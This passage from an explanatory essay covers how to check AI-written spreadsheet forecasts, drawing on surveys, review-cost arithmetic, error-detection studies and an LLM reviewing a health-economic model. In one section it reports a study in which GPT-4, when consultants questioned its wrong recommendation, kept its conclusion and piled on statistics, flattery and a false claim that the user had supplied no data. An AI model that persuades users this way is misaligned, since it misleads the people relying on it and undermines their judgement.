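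*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) overstates the 66% finding. It cites the survey as finding that 66% of employees "trust LLM outputs without checking them", when the survey found only that they had done so at least once. The same paper cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content. That may be right, but anyone repeating it should look up EY's question first.

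Resume Now, which sells tools for writing CVs, surveyed 1,012 American workers in December 2025 for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*. In the survey, 40% said they reviewed AI output every time, 25% most of the time and 17% only when something seemed off, while 18% usually trusted it as it was. Only 40% of those surveyed had used AI tools for work, and Resume Now does not say whether the others also answered the question about reviewing.

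Surveys not limited to people at work give higher numbers because they use a looser standard for what counts as checking. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users cross-checked AI output against outside sources, mostly with Google.

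In the two workplace surveys, between 56% and 65% of workers say they usually check, but the true share is probably lower because few people like to admit carelessness.

Many of these checks are also quick. According to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), 52% of engineers do quick manual calculations to check AI output, and 29% consult textbooks or manuals. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists described how they check AI-written code, and 22.5% of their answers mentioned running the code and looking at the results. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with an earlier result, and 2% mentioned asking a colleague. Someone who looks at the output is likely to notice a revenue forecast of £111m, but can't tell by looking whether £11.25m or £11.15m is correct.

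Spreadsheet authors behave similarly. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) cites surveys showing that cursory testing is common and extensive testing rare. At the university where 22 of 37 staff never tested their spreadsheets, even cursory testing was unusual. People may therefore check AI output more often than their own workbooks, although nobody seems to have asked AI users and spreadsheet authors the same question.

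AI-written workbooks may get less scrutiny than chat replies. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. When Claude produced a document, a program or something similar, users were more likely to specify what they wanted, but 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. The differences are small, and Anthropic could see only the chats, so it would have missed checks made elsewhere, such as a manager trying different inputs in Excel.

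### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

probability of an error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the forecast behind the warehouse lease has a 20% chance of containing an error that would change the decision. A reviewer would find 60% of such errors, and signing the lease by mistake would cost £200,000. The review is then worth 0.2 × 0.6 × £200,000 = £24,000. Thirty hours of review at £60 an hour costs £1,800, so the company should pay for it. If the forecast only fills a slide at a weekly meeting, and an error would cost £2,000, the same review is worth only £240 and the company should skip it.

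A check helps only if the company can still avoid some of the loss. After the company signs the lease, finding the error saves only what the company can recover, perhaps by subletting half the warehouse. A check also doesn't help if the people in charge ignore the result, as the leisure club's officers ignored the test script.

The formula does not include the time it took to build the model. A 30-hour review takes three times as long as building a model by hand in ten hours, and 180 times as long as an AI system takes to draft one in ten minutes. If both models are equally likely to be wrong, the review is worth £24,000 in either case. But a manager who has just saved a day's work will be reluctant to spend four days checking the result, and by Croll's rule that a challenge takes three to six times as long as building, an hour would be plenty for the AI draft.

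Including review time also reduces the AI system's percentage time saving from 98% to 25%. Building by hand and reviewing takes 40 hours, while generating a draft and reviewing it takes 30 hours and ten minutes. The saving is still useful, but smaller than the company expected.

A second problem is that quick drafting produces more drafts to review. In 30 hours an analyst could build three models by hand or request 180 drafts, but reviewing all the drafts would take 5,400 hours, so the company has to leave most of them unreviewed. It should choose which to review by how much money depends on them, which may have little to do with how rough they look.

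Thirty hours is reasonable for a serious review. Aurigemma and Panko report that audits of moderately sized spreadsheets at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam took 25 to 75 hours. In their own experience, commercial inspections by teams of three to five averaged about 50 hours per person, or 150 to 250 hours in total. The manager's three-input workbook would need far less time.

Organisations already spend a lot of time fixing AI output, though less of that time goes on formal review. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing “AI workslop”* reports a survey by the software company Zapier in which business users estimated that they spent an average of 4.5 hours a week cleaning up AI-generated material. Only 1% thought AI made them less productive. Workers spent those hours on faults that people had noticed, so the survey provides little information about the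 plausible errors that got through.

### What human reviewers find

People are much better at writing formulas than at finding wrong ones. Aurigemma and Panko put people's accuracy at 95% to 98% when they fill in a cell, but only 50% to 80% when they check a cell for errors.

For their own experiment, the researchers used spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company selling microwave slow cookers. Each projected income over two years, much like the sales manager's. Other students inspected one spreadsheet each and found 56% of the errors. Two error-flagging programs, one of them Excel's own, caught almost none, even though the researchers told the scorers to give the programs the benefit of the doubt.

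The programs had done much better in earlier tests. In one, the two best flagged 80% and 84% of the errors, about as many as a person would find. But the researchers had planted those errors themselves, and people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define. The slow-cooker spreadsheets contained students' accidental mistakes, including misunderstandings of the problem, which often leave the cell looking normal.

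Another test with planted errors, by Warren Anderson in 2004, shows how differently people and software fail. He had 65 experienced users and 11 programs look for the same 15 errors. These are four of them:

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
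| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |

A company would do better to use both than to choose the one with the higher average.

Even careful people miss some kinds of error far more than others. According to Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), detection rates approach 90% only for typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas, and are far lower for faulty logic and omissions. The leisure club's model left out interest on savings, which a cell-by-cell inspection would have missed because no cell was wrong.

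Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might expect. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), also by Panko, reports that software inspectors find 40% to 60% of errors when working alone and 70% to 80% in groups. Three people who each found a random half of the errors would together find 88%. Groups probably find fewer because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

Software companies nevertheless remove most errors before release. Programmers make errors in about 2% to 5% of lines, much the same rate as spreadsheet authors, but only 0.1% to 0.2% of lines are still faulty when the program ships. Aurigemma and Panko attribute this drop to the effort companies put into testing and inspection. Spreadsheets already in use, by contrast, contain almost as many errors as newly built ones. One reason is that a faulty program often crashes and has to be fixed, while a faulty spreadsheet just displays a wrong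 number.

### What an AI reviewer finds

Language models can now do some of this work for very little money. In November 2026, Ribes, Szende and colleagues presented *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, a test of Claude Opus 4.8. They took a real spreadsheet model of the costs and benefits of a cancer treatment, with 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells, and planted 72 errors in it. They first put one error in each copy of the workbook, then put all 72 in a single copy. Claude reviewed every workbook three times, with plain prompts and no special tools.

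| Errors found by | One error per workbook | All 72 in one workbook |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three reviews | 58 (81%) | 33 (46%) |
| At least one of the three reviews | 64 (89%) | 51 (71%) |

Claude found nearly all the errors in calculation logic and syntax, and nearly all the formulas that someone had overwritten with a number. A tired human reviewer could easily miss these faults among 91,000 cells. The reviews flagged a median of eight cells each, which a person could check in an hour or two.

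In all 14 errors that most reviews missed, the altered cell contained a valid formula and returned a believable number. Some values could be identified as wrong only by checking them against a source document, and some formulas pointed to the wrong cell but gave a locally plausible result. Ribes and colleagues expect that giving the model the source documents would help, but they did not test this.

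Unfortunately, the errors in AI-written workbooks now tend to be believable numbers. In MBABench-2.0, the Claude and GPT agents' wrong answers came mostly from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. A reviewer that sees only the finished workbook cannot tell, for example, that the client asked for the year's cash movement and not the balance, so it also needs the original request.

The 81% is hard to compare with the students' 56% because the workbooks and errors were different. It may also overstate how well the model would do on natural errors. Older error-flagging programs did well on planted errors but failed on natural ones, and the same could happen to some extent here, although a language model is far better at reading than those programs. The model's rate also fell to 46% when the workbook was full of errors, and nobody knows beforehand how many errors a workbook has.

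Repeating the review helped only if someone kept every finding. A single review found between 56 and 60 of the isolated errors, and a majority vote of three found 58. Following up everything that any of the three reviews flagged raised the total to 64. In the crowded workbook the gain was much larger, from 33 to 51, because the three reviews caught different errors. Correcting what the first review finds and then repeating the review would be sensible, although the study did not try this. Eight of the isolated errors were missed by all three reviews, and more repetition would probably not have found most of them.

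An AI review changes which forecasts are worth a person's time. Suppose the chance of a serious error is again 20%, but a wrong decision would lose only £50,000. Without an AI review, a human one is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £6,000, well above its £1,800 cost. If an AI reviewer first removes 80% of the errors, the chance of one remaining is about 4%. A person who found half of those would save £1,000 on average, less than the review costs. For the £200,000 lease, the human review would still be worth £4,000.

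Even "half" may be optimistic, because the remaining errors look right, and a person rereading the same formulas will miss many of them too. The 30 hours would be better spent on what the AI reviewer could not see, such as the accounts, the customer records and the email containing the board's question.

### Asking a model about its own answer

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give a reason to distrust the reply. They showed models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The two versions of the test differed only in whether the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

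All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked the models for their confidence. The models were better calibrated when the answer was shown as the user's.

That second finding is a little weaker than it sounds. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, and the models were too confident overall. Lowering their confidence across all answers would therefore have improved their calibration, even if they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The six models were also small or medium-sized and openly available, so the difference may be smaller or larger in the leading commercial systems. Still, the remedy is easy to try, since the manager can paste the forecast into a new chat and ask for a review without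 mentioning where it came from.

Arguing with the chatbot in the original conversation may be worse than useless, according to a study of 72 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The consultants used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg and her colleagues examined the record of 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and Walsh describes their findings in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

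When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendliness. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then said the user had not provided any financial data.

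Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in. An adviser who is right should defend a recommendation firmly, but here the recommendation was often wrong. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) explain in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* that they designed the task so that GPT-4's first answer would be incorrect, although consultants could find the correct one in the interviews and spreadsheet they received.

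In that earlier and larger experiment, 85% of the consultants who worked without AI chose correctly. Those with GPT-4 did 23% worse, which implies that about 65% were right. Many accepted the wrong answer without questioning it, even though their results counted towards their bonuses, and several told the researchers they found its rationale very convincing.

Some of the consultants first had half an hour of training, which included an example of GPT-4 failing at this kind of reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily. They did considerably worse than those who had no training. The researchers suspect that the training made them overconfident in their ability to use the tool. This was only one short course, but it gives some reason to doubt that a warning on a slide will help much.

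The same experiment included a task that suited GPT-4, inventing and marketing new products. The consultants' scrutiny seemed to do harm on this task, as graders gave lower rankings to work that departed further from GPT-4's draft. Weaker consultants may have edited more, so the editing may not have caused the lower rankings. But a reviewer can make good work worse, and the formula for when a check is worthwhile should count that risk against checking.

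Both BCG studies show how people behaved with GPT-4, which is now outdated. A model from late 2026 might get the brand question right at once or concede the point when challenged, though the models in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, published this year, often repeated their mistakes instead. A model that conceded whenever a user objected would be no better as a check. A model's reply to a challenge depends on how it handles objections as well as on whether the forecast is right, so the manager should look for evidence outside the conversation.

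### Tests, ranges and sources

The manager could write a test script for her revenue workbook in five minutes, like the one the objectors gave the leisure club. If she sets growth to 100% and losses to zero, revenue should double every year, to £20m, £40m and £80m. If someone has miscopied the formula so that the third year refers to empty cells, the third-year figure will be £40m, the same as the second. If the AI system pasted in a finished number, the third-year figure will still be £11.15m, as it was before the test.

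A test like this needs a correct answer to compare with. That answer is easy to find for doubling, but Aurigemma and Panko point out that in a realistic case the only way to get it may be to build another spreadsheet. Test scripts also cannot show whether 8% was a sensible guess. The evidence for test scripts comes mostly from practice, in software development and in cases like the club's. Writing the tests before asking an AI system for the workbook seems a good idea, because the author then cannot fit them to the result. Its benefit for AI-written workbooks is still a hypothesis.

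People tend to drop a sensitivity range when they copy a figure, so it may help to state the range as a condition on the decision. The warehouse pays for itself only if third-year revenue passes £10.5m. With growth at 8%, that requires

£10m × (1.08 × (1 − loss rate))³ > £10.5m

which is true as long as customers worth less than about 5.9% of revenue leave each year. The board paper could then say, "The warehouse pays if we lose less than 5.9% of our business a year; we expect to lose 4%." A director can compare that with her own experience, and nobody can shorten it to £11.2m without noticing. Whether it would survive four rewrites better than a range is untested. The nearest evidence is Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people do believe an answer less when it comes with an admission of doubt.

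Tracing inputs to their sources has better support, because it can catch the errors that AI reviewers miss. When Claude rebuilt published health models, it extracted over 90% of the inputs correctly. In a model with 200 inputs, that could still leave almost 20 wrong. Each would be a believable number in a valid formula, so someone would have to compare the inputs with the original article to find the errors.

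This is slow, but the manager can use the sensitivity test to decide where to start. Changing her 8% growth rate by two percentage points moves third-year revenue by about £600,000, while an error of £10,000 in the starting revenue moves it by about £11,000. She should therefore spend her time on the growth rate. Tracing it will lead only to her own guess, but the board needs to know that the rate is a guess.

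### Building the model twice

Building a model a second time, independently, can catch a misunderstanding that checking the formulas would miss. If two people work from the manager's brief and get £11.15m and £12.60m, somebody will have to ask whether the 8% already allows for departing customers. A second version used to double the cost of a model, but with an AI system it takes minutes.

It is difficult to make a check independent. White, Shah and Milev, in *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility*, describe an analyst who twice used a language model to rebuild a validated Excel model of a treatment for a metabolic disease, both times in the programming language R. The two new versions agreed with each other to within 1%, but both differed from the original by 5% to 8%. Someone who had only the new versions would have found their agreement reassuring. But the same analyst built both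 from the same specification using AI, so they could also share mistakes or choices. White and colleagues think the difference from the original came from decisions about implementation, which need not have been errors.

A company should therefore give the second build to a different person, or at least to a different company's AI model, and supply the original brief instead of the first workbook. The second build can still repeat the first one's error. In the MBABench-2.0 tests, seven agents made the same misreading and reported the same wrong balance.

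White and colleagues were mainly interested in how the analyst worked. For one version, the analyst handed over the whole specification and let the AI system build everything in a single pass. For the other, the analyst specified and took responsibility for each component. Afterwards the analyst answered questions about both versions without looking at the code:

| | Single pass | Component by component |
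|---|---|---|
| Score on the quiz | 66% | 82.5% |
| Answers that only restated the specification | 7 | 0 |
| Unverified claims about what the code did | 14 | 1 |
| Code quality | 86.9% | 99.5% |

The 14 unverified claims are the most worrying result for an organisation. If a director asks how the forecast handles departing customers, the presenter may, in good faith, describe what the specification required without knowing whether the workbook does it. The director will reasonably assume the presenter has checked.

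This was a study of one analyst, who knew which version was which and may have learned from building the first one. Language models did the grading. So the percentages mean little, but the general result is plausible, since people usually understand a thing better if they built it in pieces. Building in pieces also lets a company get some checking done during construction, when the analyst is paying attention anyway. White and colleagues do not report how many extra hours the slower method took, which would be useful to know.

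### Writing down an answer first

A manager who forecasts her client's renewal before asking the chatbot will at least notice if the two answers differ. In the BCG experiment, 85% of consultants working without GPT-4 reached the right answer. Most of those who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer could therefore probably have written down the right one first, and seeing the difference might have made them look again.

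The two experiments closest to office forecasting did not test whether writing down an answer before consulting AI protects people from its influence. In one, all the executives forecast Nvidia's share price first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still became more optimistic. Because everyone forecast first, the experiment cannot show whether doing so protected them at all. In the other, the BCG consultants did not record an answer to the brand question before opening GPT-4.

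It does leave a useful record. If the manager wrote 85% and the final paper has 70%, a director can ask why she changed it. But she has to do some of the work she hoped to avoid, so she will probably use this method only for forecasts that matter.

Walsh relays a more automated option: "judge agents", AI systems whose only task is to criticise the output of others. Kellogg and her colleagues did not test this in the BCG study. Ribes and colleagues' results suggest that such an agent would be good at finding broken formulas but poor at questioning a plausible figure such as 8%, unless someone gave it the evidence to do so.

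### Measuring the reviewer and scoring the forecast

A company can estimate how good its own checks are by planting errors. Aurigemma and Panko credit the method to the software engineer Harlan Mills. Suppose someone secretly adds ten errors to a workbook, and the reviewer finds six of them along with nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer also found about 60% of the real errors, so the workbook had about 15 and about six remain.

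Real errors are usually harder to find than planted ones, so there are probably more than six left. But the method gives the company its own estimate of the chance of finding an error. The cost formula requires this estimate, which otherwise comes from experiments on students. The method works equally well for AI reviewers. Someone must remove the planted errors afterwards.

The last remedy is to score forecasts once the results are in, using the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and the size of the error for amounts. It is the only remedy here that measures warrant directly. The company has to save each forecast when someone makes it, with the date, the range, the reasons and the version of any AI system involved. It should save all of them, because otherwise people will mainly remember the spectacular failures and the lucky hits.

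Most companies make too few large forecasts to learn much this way, but they can get more results by scoring the assumptions as well. One assumption in the analyst's note is that customers worth 4% of revenue will leave each year. After twelve months, the company can check the actual figure in the sales ledger. If it was 8%, the board will have two years' warning that the £11.2m is at risk.
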